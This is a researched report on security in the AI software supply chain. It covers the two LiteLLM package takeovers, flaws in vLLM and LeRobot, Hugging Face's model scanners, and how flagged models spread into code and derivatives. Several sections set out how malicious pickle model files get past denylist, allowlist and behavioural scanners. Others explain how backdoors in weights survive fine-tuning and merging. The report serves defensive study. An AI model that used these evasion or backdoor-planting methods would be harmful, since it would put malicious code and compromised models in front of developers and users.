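The accounts differ on how long people could download the malicious releases. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which blocked further downloads. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. At LiteLLM's usual rate, people would have installed fewer than 80,000 copies of all versions in 40 minutes, so PyPI's longer time is much more plausible.

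PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations in that period fetched the newest version because the user had not specified a version. People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made copy of the program and everything it needs) were safe, because its developers had fixed the version of every dependency.

In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data with 433,909 files. It traced 118,829 of these, all from machines that automatically build and test software, to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Many of the other files contain passwords with nothing to identify the owner, so some organisations may not know they need to replace theirs. CloudSEK, another security company, counted a similar number of exposed organisations in a separate dataset but stressed that these were not confirmed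 breaches.

The March releases received several advisory identifiers:

- **PYSEC-2026-2:** PyPI's advisory, published on 24 March.
- **MAL-2026-2144:** the entry in a database of malicious packages.
- **GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76:** GitHub's advisory, published on 25 March.

None of these is a CVE ID, and Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting litellm package* (2026) lists the CVE as "not available". The missing ID probably made little difference to users whose tools read the other databases. The description in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) is a more practical problem. It says the malicious code runs when a program imports LiteLLM, so someone who had installed 1.82.8 but never used it could wrongly conclude that they were safe.

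### The second LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM's developers tightened their release process after March by moving to Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces permanent upload tokens with short-lived ones, and by starting to sign their Docker images. An attacker still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a leaked key rather than the software vulnerability suspected in early reports. In May a LiteLLM employee accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company removed the key from the public code and noted that it needed to be revoked, but never revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the system and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's account. They used that token to steal two more from engineers.

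The attacker then changed the release process to build from a lookalike repository, `Berri-AI/litellm`, instead of the real `BerriAI/litellm`. Normally, an account locked to one device in LiteLLM's office had to approve each release. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to ship fixes faster, so the attacker could start the release with one stolen token and approve it with another. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

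Trusted Publishers and signatures did not help, because they show that a release came from LiteLLM's own pipeline, and this release did. They would have made the March attack harder, because that attacker had a stolen PyPI token but did not control the pipeline.

The malicious version was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). This time the public Docker images, including the one tagged `latest`, were also affected for about two and a half hours. The malware again ran whenever Python started. It looked for the same sorts of credentials as in March, and for login files from AI tools such as Codex, Claude and Cursor.

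The malware also made the usual check for an infected version unsafe. Python's installer, pip, is a Python program, so checking the version with it would start the malware again. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports the developers' advice to first use the command line to delete the malicious files, and preferably to rebuild the whole environment.

Besides LiteLLM, attackers have this year taken over `mistralai`, the Python package from the French AI company Mistral. Version 2.4.6 contained malware in May. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that attack, it left a file on Linux called `transformers.pyz`, a name that would not look out of place on a machine that runs models.

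### LeRobot and the data it trusted

Attackers can exploit a serious mistake in a package without taking the package over. LeRobot, Hugging Face's library for controlling robots with AI models, had one such flaw, CVE-2026-25874. Robots often lack the computing power to run their own models, so LeRobot can run the model on a separate server. The robot sends camera images and other readings over the network, and the server sends back movement commands.

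LeRobot used pickle to read these messages, so a message could run code just as a malicious model file can. The server did not require a login and the connection was not encrypted, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could run commands on it. The same flaw affected the program on the robot's side. Safetensors could not have prevented this, because the attack did not involve a model file.

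INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) lists the flaw at 9.3 under CVSS version 4 and 9.8 under version 3. Both scores apply to a server that an attacker can reach. Someone who only used LeRobot to train a model, without starting the server or the robot program, would not have been exposed to this attack.

The advisories are less clear about a fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) lists versions up to 0.5.1 as vulnerable. Positive Technologies' *Lerobot · Lerobot · CVE-2026-25874* lists everything before 0.6.0, which suggests that 0.6.0 contains the fix. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25874* includes a CISA note, dated 24 April 2026, that records a working demonstration but no attacks.

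### Two flaws that combined in vLLM

CVE-2026-22778 let an attacker run commands on a vLLM server by sending it the address of a malicious video. The server had to be running a model that accepts video. The attack combined a leak in vLLM with a bug in software that vLLM depends on:

1. The attacker sent an invalid image. Pillow produced an error message containing a memory address, and vLLM returned the message to the attacker.
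2. The attacker sent a link to a video that exploited a bug in the decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format. The decoder, part of the OpenCV and FFmpeg software, wrote data past the end of the memory set aside for it. This let the attacker take control of the program.

The leaked address helps an attacker because operating systems place a program's data at random locations in memory, and a wrong guess will usually just crash the program. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22778* says that the leak cut the number of possible guesses from 4 billion to about eight.

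By default, vLLM did not require a password or key, so anyone who could send it a request could attack it. Turning on the optional API key did not fully prevent such attacks, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). The flaw scored 9.8 for severity and affected versions from 0.8.3 until the developers fixed it in 0.14.1. There seems to be no public report of an attack that used it.

NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* classifies the flaw as putting sensitive information into a log file. That category covers only the leaked address, so a company that sorted its vulnerabilities by category might have underestimated this one. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* gives a better idea of the danger, rating the flaw critical because an attacker does not need to log in or get a user to do anything.

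### A LiteLLM flaw that attackers exploited

Attackers exploited a LiteLLM vulnerability, CVE-2026-42271, which is unrelated to the two takeovers. LiteLLM let users test a connection to an outside tool before saving it. Users could specify a command for the test, and LiteLLM ran it on the server. Anyone with a valid key could do this, even with few other permissions.

Exploiting the LiteLLM flaw on its own required a key, which made it look less dangerous than it was. LiteLLM uses a package called Starlette to handle web requests, and a separate flaw in Starlette, CVE-2026-48710, let attackers get past the login check. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai confirmed that an attacker could combine the two flaws to run commands without a key. LiteLLM 1.83.7 and Starlette 1.0.1 fixed the flaws.

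On 8 June CISA added the LiteLLM flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). CISA gave US federal agencies until 22 June to deal with the flaw. It did not describe the attacks, so it is unclear whether the attackers also used the Starlette flaw.

### Why advisories work well for packages

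Advisories about packages can be very precise:

| Advisory | Package | Affected versions | What users should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22778 | `vllm` | 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1 | Upgrade to 0.14.1 or later |
| CVE-2026-25874 | `lerobot` | Up to 0.5.1 | Upgrade, apparently to 0.6.0 or later |
| PYSEC-2026-388 | `litellm` | All versions before 1.84.0 | Upgrade to 1.84.0 or later |
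| PYSEC-2026-2 | `litellm` | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Remove them and replace all credentials |

A program can compare these names and version numbers with a list of what a company has installed, without anyone inspecting the code. This also works for dependencies the company did not know it had. Most packages have maintainers who can confirm a problem and publish a corrected release under the same name, so users know where to get the fix.

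Other organisations can easily reuse the information. For example, GitLab has an entry for another vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-22807, in which the server ran a model's custom Python code without checking `trust_remote_code`. This is similar to the Diffusers flaws. The entry links to GitHub's advisory, a PyPI record and ten update notices from Red Hat, so a company can learn about the flaw from whichever of these sources it already uses.

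Advisories are less useful for stopping a malicious release, because they usually come too late. PYSEC-2026-2 appeared about three hours after PyPI had quarantined LiteLLM. By then it mainly helped people find out whether they had already installed the malware. PyPI recommends setting the installer to ignore releases less than three days old, which would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM uploads. This setting also delays urgent security fixes by three days unless the user makes an exception for them.

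Records can also be slow or confusing after a second attack. On 29 October, eight days after the attack, the maintainers of the malicious-package database added version 1.107.0 to the existing March entry instead of creating a new one. A company that had dealt with that entry in March could easily miss the change. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) also contains a detailed description of the malware directly above a result from Amazon's scanner, which found no malicious code in 1.107.0.

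## How models are scanned, and what the scanners miss

Hugging Face scans every file its members upload, and several security companies run their own checks. These scanners catch simple attacks, but researchers have built malicious models that get past all of them. The scanners also flag many harmless models, so a warning is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

### What happens after an upload

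Hugging Face scans each commit with ClamAV, a free antivirus program, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. A badge beside each file shows the result. A missing badge can mean that the file is still waiting to be scanned or that the scan failed. Scanning can take a few minutes, so people may download a new model before the scan finishes.

Hugging Face also runs its own scan on pickle files. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, the scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and lists the functions and classes the file would import. The list appears next to the file, with suspicious imports highlighted.

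Other companies have added scanners since. JFrog's arrived in March 2025, according to DevOps Digest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* (2025), along with a "JFrog Certified" checkmark. In October 2025 VirusTotal (2025), a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, announced that its results would also appear on the hub. The network equipment company Cisco now provides the ClamAV scanning and has extended the program to look for dangerous code in pickle files. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, a study of attacks on these scanners, list five in use on Hugging Face:

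| Scanner | What it reads | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Every file | Known malware, and dangerous code in pickle files |
| Hugging Face's pickle scan | Pickle files, including most PyTorch models | Imports that are not on a list of safe ones |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Pickle, Keras and other model formats | Known ways of attacking through a model file |
| JFrog | Model files | Code in the file, and signs that it does harm |
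| VirusTotal | Model files, datasets and related files | Anything that one of its antivirus engines recognises |

A warning apparently does not stop anyone from downloading the file. Hugging Face's documentation describes badges and messages but no block on downloads, and advises the owner to remove the suspicious file. Kellas and colleagues report that the harmless flair model flagged by Hugging Face's scanner had more than a million downloads. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the warning as a small tag for people browsing the hub. A developer who loads a model by name in a script may never open the model's page.

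Code outside the model file gets less attention. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine file types that the company's commercial scanner, Xray, checks on Hugging Face, and Python source code is not among them. Hugging Face showed no warning for `mistral-7b-utterance`, a repository that contains only code.

### Lists of forbidden and allowed functions

A pickle file must name a function to call it, so the simplest scanners compare those names with a denylist of dangerous functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, and Protect AI's free tool ModelScan both work this way. The method is fast, but many Python functions will run a command if given the right arguments, and nobody has a complete list of them.

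Some functions are useful to both attackers and honest developers. For example, PickleScan and ModelScan flag `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, although harmless models often need it.

A scanner that uses an allowlist flags every function that nobody has approved, which makes it harder to evade than one that uses a denylist but produces many more false alarms. Fickling, a free tool from the security company Trail of Bits, flagged 2,834 of 3,000 popular models that Pradhan and colleagues had chosen as harmless examples.

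Hugging Face's pickle scan uses both kinds of list and leaves users to judge any function that appears on neither. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, argue that users are badly placed to do this. Harmless models often import unlisted functions, so people get used to the warnings and stop reading them. Even those who read them may learn little, because a function that can run an attacker's code often has a harmless-looking name. Their argument seems right, especially since Kellas and colleagues had to read a library's source code to confirm that a single model was safe.

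Data-flow analysis tracks what a program does with information, as well as which functions it calls. For example, opening a private key file may be harmless, but passing its contents to a function that sends data over the network probably isn't. MalHug, a research tool, applied this method and a search for suspicious patterns to code from model files and dataset loading scripts. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports that MalHug identified 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face. Pradhan and colleagues put the number scanned at 760,000.

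### Rules taken from the library's own code

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues developed, makes a separate allowlist for each library. A library's source code shows which functions its models need, so anything else in a model file is suspect. The tool works in four steps:

1. The user names the library and the class of model that it should produce.
2. PickleBall reads the source code of that class to find out what kinds of object the model contains, then does the same for each of those objects.
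3. It makes one list of functions and classes that a file may import, and a much shorter list of those it may call. A function gets onto the shorter list if the library's own `__reduce__` methods use it.
4. When the user loads a model, a modified pickle interpreter enforces both lists.

PickleBall's list for ultralytics allows a model file to import 1,816 functions and classes but call only 61. If a file imports something that is not on the list, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. The placeholder allows some models to load even though they contain information that is no longer needed after training.

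Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. It blocked all 84 and loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%). PyTorch's restricted mode also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157 harmless models (62.3%). The difference was greatest for flair, where PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 models and the restricted mode loaded none.

Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall failed to load, 44 came from ultralytics and the related library YOLOv5. These models often refer to a function by a different name from the one in the source code. PickleBall loaded 182 of the other 189 harmless models (96%), so fixing this problem would help a great deal. For now the limitation is serious, because the ultralytics models in the test had 38 million downloads a month.

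PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds per library to make its lists of approved functions, and enforcing them added less than a millisecond to a typical model's loading time. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall could analyse them. The user also has to know which class a model belongs to, which is why Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their large tests. In theory, an attacker could still do harm by combining approved functions, though Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack.

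### Watching what a model does

Another approach is to run the model in isolation and record what it does. Ali and Case built ModelShield for this. It loads a model, gives it a made-up input and records its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files, start programs or use the network. It then separates the model's calls from those of the surrounding software.

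ModelShield looks for 195 harmful sequences of actions, such as opening a private key, reading it, connecting to an outside address and sending data there. It also compares the amount of data read with the amount sent, to distinguish a theft from two unrelated actions. The attacker's choice of Python function doesn't matter, because the system calls are much the same.

ModelShield's median check takes 12.3 seconds, and one copy can process about 4,900 models a day. Hugging Face has been gaining about 6,600 repositories a day, so a few copies could probably keep up. However, the tool's limit of 5 gigabytes per file rules out some large weight files.

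ModelShield can also miss code that does nothing during the test. A payload might wait for a certain date or input, need a package that isn't installed, or work only on Windows, whereas the test runs on Linux.

In spring 2026 Ali and Case scanned 145,000 recently uploaded models on Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 models there and found 105 more. They describe four of the 146 as real malware:

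- **`lqc_model`:** This repository claimed to hold a Qwen2 model that needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weight file was only 10.2 kilobytes. Loading it gave the attacker a remote command line. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners flagged it.
- **`test-lora-weights`:** These were the fake adapter weights that collected information about the victim's computer.
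- **`minilm-finetuned`:** This model posed as a version of the small language model MiniLM and started command-line programs when loaded. ModelShield found it within an hour of upload, by which time it already had 126 downloads.
- **`aaaadsdf`:** This model posed as a version of Llama. It searched the victim's command history for credentials and opened a remote command line. ModelShield found it after three hours.

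Hugging Face removed the first of these within two days and disabled the last after Ali and Case reported it. There is no evidence of how many people loaded the files.

PickleScan flagged 23 of the first 41 models, ModelScan flagged 12, and ModelAudit, another free scanner, flagged 38. ModelShield flagged all 41, but that means little because Ali and Case chose these models from its results. They ran a fairer check on 10,000 models, using four other scanners to look for malicious models that ModelShield had missed. Those scanners found eight malicious models, five of which ModelShield had detected. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their payload ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

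### How the tools compare

Several tools have been tested on the same 336 models from the PickleBall study. The table combines results from Kellas and colleagues and from Ali and Case. For PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted mode, a false alarm is a harmless model that failed to load.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 84) | False alarms (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Mainly a denylist | 79 | 16 |
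| ModelScan | Denylist | 75 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Denylist and other rules | 82 | 91 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | Allowlist | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |
| Casey and colleagues' tool | System calls during loading | 44 | 0 |
| ModelShield | System calls during loading and use | 47 | 0 |

These results probably overstate how well denylists work. Kellas and colleagues took 82 of the 84 malicious models from earlier scans of Hugging Face, so the set contains few attacks that had gone undetected.

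ModelShield's low score depends partly on what counts as malicious. Of the 37 models it missed, 23 ran without doing any harm, and 16 of those only printed text. Another had no payload. Five needed packages that were missing, and ModelShield caught them once Ali and Case installed the packages.

Ali and Case describe ModelShield as the only tool they evaluated that raised no false alarms. They did not test Casey and colleagues' tool, though Kellas and colleagues had already found that it raised none on the same models. Across Hugging Face, however, Ali and Case report that 84% of that tool's flags were false.

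### How attackers get past the scanners

An attacker can get past a denylist by using a function that is not on it. Liu and colleagues searched Python's built-in libraries and three packages that AI software commonly uses. They combined program analysis with a language model that wrote and tested possible attacks, and found 133 functions that could help an attacker run code, read or write files, or use the network. They tried each function against PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's pickle scan and Protect AI's online scanner. Protect AI's scanner did best but missed 89% of them, and the other three missed nearly all.

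Once developers know about such functions, they can add them to their lists. When Ali and Case tested a newer version of PickleScan on 15 functions from this research, it caught 11. The 15 included several of the best-known dangerous functions, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

Attackers can also exploit differences between how a scanner and a loader read the same file. AI libraries accept many kinds of archive and compression, some only for compatibility with old models. Liu and colleagues found 22 routes by which five libraries could load a pickle file. They tested each route with an obvious payload, and all four scanners missed it in 19 cases.

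The best-known real case is nullifAI, which the security company ReversingLabs reported in February 2025. Some articles in May 2026 presented it as new. ReversingLabs found two malicious PyTorch models on Hugging Face, and PickleScan did not flag them, probably because they were packed in an archive format PyTorch doesn't normally use. But PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them, so the victim would have had to unpack or load them some other way. The `lqc_model` attack was more practical because it used an outdated format that PyTorch still accepts.

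A scanner may also stop with an error at a malformed part of a file, while the loader carries on or has already run the payload. Liu and colleagues found nine such errors in scanners and the code they use to open archives, and seven of them worked against all four scanners.

Software makers responded differently to these findings. Protect AI improved its online scanner and paid a $6,000 reward, and the Keras developers closed one of the loading routes. The developers of TorchServe, which runs PyTorch models, said the route in their software was intentional. NVIDIA fixed one route in its NeMo library but postponed fixing another for a year because a fix would have made the software unusable. Scanners will therefore have to check for some of these routes for a long time.

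Pradhan and colleagues took a different approach in July 2026. A pickle file contains only the name of the function it wants, and Python looks for that name among the packages on the user's computer. If the attacker can persuade the user to install a certain package, the name can lead to harmful code that is not in the model file. The researchers tested three versions, with 1,000 altered models for each:

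| Tool | Function from a package on PyPI | Function in a file beside the model | Replacement for an approved function | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| Casey and colleagues' tool | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

The researchers also uploaded a few examples to Hugging Face. The replacement attack got past all five of the hub's scanners. Hugging Face's own pickle scan marked the other two kinds of attack as suspicious, but the other four scanners missed them.

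Pradhan and colleagues say that their attack evades ten scanners, but Fickling flagged every sample, along with nearly everything else. They also believe it is the first attack to get past PyTorch's restricted mode, but that claim overlooks the flaw that PyTorch fixed in version 2.6.0. The replacement attack has a more basic weakness, because the victim has to install the attacker's package, and a malicious package can run code without a model. The attack does show that scanning the model file alone cannot establish that a model is safe if its instructions tell users to install other software.

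### Why counts of malicious models disagree

Published counts of malicious models on Hugging Face range from 14 to nearly 17,000:

| Source | What was checked | Models reported |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's database, as Nguyen and colleagues found it | Scan results up to January 2026 | 16,977 |
| Ali and Case | About 329,000 models, March to August 2026 | 146 |
| MalHug | More than 705,000 models | 91 |
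| Casey and colleagues | About 13,000 model files | 14 |

The largest number is a count of flags, which harmless files can also receive. The smaller numbers come from researchers who looked for signs of harmful behaviour. JFrog falls in between. Its scanner first finds models that run code when they load, and a further check is used to decide whether that code is malicious. JFrog warns that its findings often differ from Hugging Face's "Dangerous" label, and that either can flag a model the other does not.

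Researchers also disagree about what counts as malicious. Ali and Case confirmed one model as an attack although it only ran a command normally used to create an empty file. Many such files are probably tests or demonstrations. Some come from security researchers, including Pradhan and colleagues, who named one of their uploads `dont_download_this`. Scanners should flag these files, but counting them as attacks exaggerates how many criminals use the hub.

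Ali and Case call four of the samples real malware, which is about one in 82,000 of the Hugging Face models scanned. This rate is a better guide to how often people upload models to do harm. The true rate must be higher, since ModelShield misses some attacks and does not check for poisoned weights or altered chat templates.

### How many warnings are real

As with backdoor detectors, even an accurate scanner will produce mostly false warnings, because malicious models are rare. The Malspark scan found five malicious repositories among 226,310 that contained GGUF files. If a scanner caught all five but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would produce about 2,263 false warnings, and only 0.2% of its warnings would be real. For half of its warnings to be real, it could flag no more than about one harmless repository in 45,000.

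The scanners' actual results are not much better. In the sample of 10,000 models that Ali and Case checked, the four other scanners flagged 565 between them. Only the eight malicious models, or 1.4% of those flagged, were flagged correctly.

Tests on a few hundred models cannot show whether a scanner is accurate enough for a hub. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models, but a scanner with a 1% false alarm rate would get the same result about 8% of the time.

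Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scanner, because those that only read files catch payloads that never run during a test. A hub could use the fast scanners to pick out suspicious files, then run those files in isolation. At ModelShield's average speed, checking all 565 flagged models would take about three hours. But if the hub then cleared every model that did nothing harmful during the test, it would clear three of the eight malicious ones.

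## How unsafe models spread into other models and software

A warning on a model's page may never reach someone who gets the model through another program or uses a model built from it. Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens by searching public code, software packages, derivative models and hosted applications for the 16,977 Hugging Face models in Protect AI's database of scan results.

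### How the researchers traced the models

They used a different method for each route:

- **Code:** They searched GitHub for each model's exact name and downloaded every file that contained it.
- **Packages:** They recorded the packages that those GitHub projects had published. Most were container images, such as Docker images.
- **Derivative models:** They followed the `base_model` tags on Hugging Face in both directions, from each flagged model to its parents and to the models made from it.
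- **Applications:** They searched for the names in the code of Hugging Face Spaces.

| Route | Flagged models involved | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Derivative models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives, including 43 with flags of their own |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

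Four models account for about half of the 419 derivatives: Ultralytics' YOLO11 has 100, `BARTBana_v5` has 50, the medical language model `medalpaca-7b` has 32, and a sentiment classifier has 24.

The scanner flags about 10% of the derivatives, compared with less than 1% of all models on the hub. This doesn't prove that the derivatives inherited anything harmful, because people who fine-tune a model usually save it with the same library as the original, and the scanner may be flagging the way that library saves files.

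The researchers also found that 57 of the 3,765 flagged models with a declared parent have a parent that was flagged too. The 57 should match the 43 flagged derivatives, since both figures count flagged models made from other flagged models. In the results table, 57 seems to be the number of parents instead, which might explain the difference if some models have several parents. Either way, only a few dozen of the 3,765 could have inherited their problem from a parent that the scanner had also flagged.

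### One model on all four routes

The sentiment classifier, which Nguyen and colleagues call `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, labels text as positive, neutral or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads. The GitHub search found 594 mentions in 449 repositories, including the language library Spark NLP and the automation tool Activepieces. The model also appeared in 82 Spaces. Its 24 derivatives had 11,925 downloads, more than half the total for all 419 derivatives.

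Only four of the 24 derivatives had moved to safetensors. The others still used PyTorch's pickle-based `.bin` format. One of them, *wnic00 / distilbert-p1* on Hugging Face, has a 541-megabyte `pytorch_model.bin`. Hugging Face's pickle scan had produced warnings for several derivatives, but most had no scan result.

Some of these connections are weaker than they sound. Nguyen and colleagues write that five repositories publish container images containing the model, but the method they describe only links packages to repositories. They do not report opening the images, which may contain only code that mentions the model. In Activepieces, the model's name appears in a TypeScript file. TypeScript cannot open a pickle file by itself, so another program would have to load the model.

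### What the flag on this model rests on

Protect AI gave distilbert-student the code PYTCH-100, the more serious of two grades. In another entry in the same database, Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models*, this code means that the scanner detected "arbitrary code execution" on loading, and the verdict is "Unsafe". Of the equivalent pickle codes, 100 covers "potentially malicious code" (Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT PKL 100*), and 101 covers suspicious code that Protect AI has not conclusively found to be malicious (Protect AI's *PAIT PKL 101*).

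Nguyen and colleagues do not name the file or function that triggered the flag, so it is unclear whether the model contains a payload. The Hugging Face model card for *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student* includes a log from May 2023 of the owner training the model with one of Hugging Face's own scripts and saving the weights as `pytorch_model.bin`. This suggests an ordinary model in an old format, although somebody could have changed the file later.

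A scanner can also flag a file that the loader doesn't read. In a Space that runs the tool LLMGuard, Hugging Face marked the safetensors weights as safe but `training_args.bin`, which records the settings of a training run, as unsafe. Protect AI doesn't flag every repository that has this file. It rated one such repository as safe in *xshubhamx / distilbert-base-uncased*.

Other flagged models also look ordinary. YOLO11, the flagged model with the most derivatives, comes from Ultralytics, and Kellas and colleagues found that Ultralytics models often need functions outside PyTorch's approved list. In *jameslahm / yoloe*, Palo Alto Networks gives the same PYTCH-100 verdict to a repository for another object-detection model. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the owners of a model from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, complained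 about an unsafe warning and said they were "pretty sure" it was wrong. The thread doesn't show whether they were right.

Nguyen and colleagues are inconsistent about what a flag means. Their results section describes widely used flagged models as "confirmed malicious artifacts", but their discussion of ethics treats flags as signs of risk, not proof. The second interpretation fits the evidence much better.

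### How developers use flagged models in code

To find out how developers use these models, Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. They replaced every flagged model's name with the same placeholder and turned each program into a graph of its functions, data and conditions. Software then searched the graphs for recurring structures connected to the placeholder. It found 809, which the researchers reduced to 195 and sorted into four patterns:

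| Pattern | What the code does with the model's name | Highest count for one library |
|---|---|---|
| Direct usage | Passes it straight to a function that downloads or loads the model | 121, in Transformers |
| Local propagation | Stores it in a variable, then passes the variable to such a function | 115, in Transformers |
| Method propagation | Sends it through a function that the developer wrote | 5, in Ultralytics |
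| Condition-guarded propagation | Uses it only if some condition is true | 27, in PyTorch |

Direct usage is the easiest to spot, because the model's name and the loading function are on the same line. In the next two patterns, the loading line has a variable or a file path instead, which a reviewer has to trace back to find the model. The conditions in the fourth pattern were for choosing between models, checking whether the computer already had a copy, or other purposes unrelated to safety.

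None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from or whether its files had changed. This probably reflects common practice, but some of the 817 projects may still have made such a check. The software kept only the 50 most frequent structures for each library, so it would have missed a check that few developers used. The researchers had also removed most text strings from the graphs. A commit identifier is a text string, so the software could have missed cases where a developer pinned the model to a reviewed version.

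### How many references put someone at risk

The figure of 5,040 repositories is a poor estimate of how many projects load a dangerous model. Only 817 of them, about one in six, mentioned a flagged model in Python code outside test files. The most frequently mentioned model, `tiny-random-OnnxStableDiffusionPipeline`, appeared 976 times in 350 repositories. It is a test model from Hugging Face that developers mainly use in automated tests.

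Nguyen and colleagues also looked for code that loads a flagged model in a way that could trigger the reported problem. They found 554 cases and judged 553 unsafe:

- In 272 cases, the code used a function that they considered to have no safeguard, such as `transformers.pipeline`.
- In 261 cases, the developer had turned off a safeguard or left its setting out.
- In 20 cases, the code loaded a Keras or TensorFlow model that could do harm during use. Sixteen of these were Keras calls that did not set `safe_mode`.

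But a project that leaves out a safety setting may still be protected, because Keras and PyTorch now turn on their safeguards by default and Transformers prefers safetensors. Many of the 553 cases may therefore be safe with current software, except where those protections have flaws. The researchers do not report checking which versions the projects used. Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the paper, noted that it gives no evidence that these cases are exploitable.

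The 48 places where developers had explicitly turned on `trust_remote_code` are more worrying, especially if they had not pinned a commit.

The study also doesn't cover exposure through private code, model names that a program assembles while running, or other model hubs. Its list of flagged models may be incomplete. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reported unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models by April 2025, three times as many as Nguyen and colleagues used. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the difference, though they may have left out the less serious findings.

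Programs built with different libraries often rely on the same few download functions, such as `hf_hub_download`. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these functions should warn users, or require approval, before fetching a flagged model. This would reach developers who never open the model's page, but they would probably learn to dismiss the warnings unless scanners raised far fewer false alarms.

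### What a derivative model inherits

A derivative can inherit a problem from its parent only if the harmful part survives the process of making the derivative. If a developer fine-tunes a model with a payload in its pickle file, the payload runs when the developer loads the model. After training, Transformers writes the weights from memory to a new file. The payload was instructions in the old file, not part of the weights, so it normally doesn't get into the new one.

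This is true even if the developer saves the new model in pickle format. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that distilbert-student's problem may have spread to derivatives that still use `.bin`, but using the same format doesn't show that they contain the same payload. The risk is greater with libraries that save whole Python objects, because a harmful object could be saved again with the rest. A payload could also infect other files on the developer's computer, including the new model.

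A backdoor in the weights can carry over to fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning starts from those weights. Switching to safetensors doesn't affect the backdoor. Further training may weaken it, as it did in Souly and colleagues' language-switching model.

| Derivative | Payload in the parent's pickle file | Parent's chat template | Backdoor in the parent's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model saved to a new file | Usually lost | Usually copied | May survive |
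| Merged model | Usually lost | Copied if the merged model uses that parent's tokenizer | Usually weaker, but may survive |
| GGUF copy | Lost | Usually copied | May survive, and compression can activate some |
| Separate adapter | Still in the base model, and can run each time someone loads it | Used unless the adapter supplies its own | Still in the base model, though the adapter may change its effect |

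Merging reduces the changes that the attacker made to the weights. Suppose two models come from the same base model, with weights W. One has a backdoor, which changed the weights by D, and the other's fine-tuning changed them by E. An equal average of the two is:

W + ½D + ½E

Half of the attacker's change to the weights remains. The backdoor might fail completely or still work almost every time, because a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights. The LoRATK attack shows that a backdoor can survive when people combine adapters.

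An adapter published on its own inherits the most from its base model, because everyone who uses the adapter also has to load that model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) surveyed about 63,000 models on Hugging Face and found that newer generative models, which produce text or images, overwhelmingly used adapters, while classifiers mostly used full fine-tuning. Distilbert-student is a classifier, so its derivatives are probably among those least likely to inherit a pickle payload.

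Harmful code can also spread between models that share no weights, such as when a developer copies a malicious chat template or Python file from one model into another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) would not count the second model as a derivative of the first, because it only counts models that reuse another model's weights.

### Models that do not name their parent

Nguyen and colleagues could trace a derivative only if it had a `base_model` tag, and *modelDNA* (2026) reports that these tags are often missing. Some tags don't come from the uploader. Hugging Face lists a change to one repository in which an automated account called Librarian Bot added the tag later.

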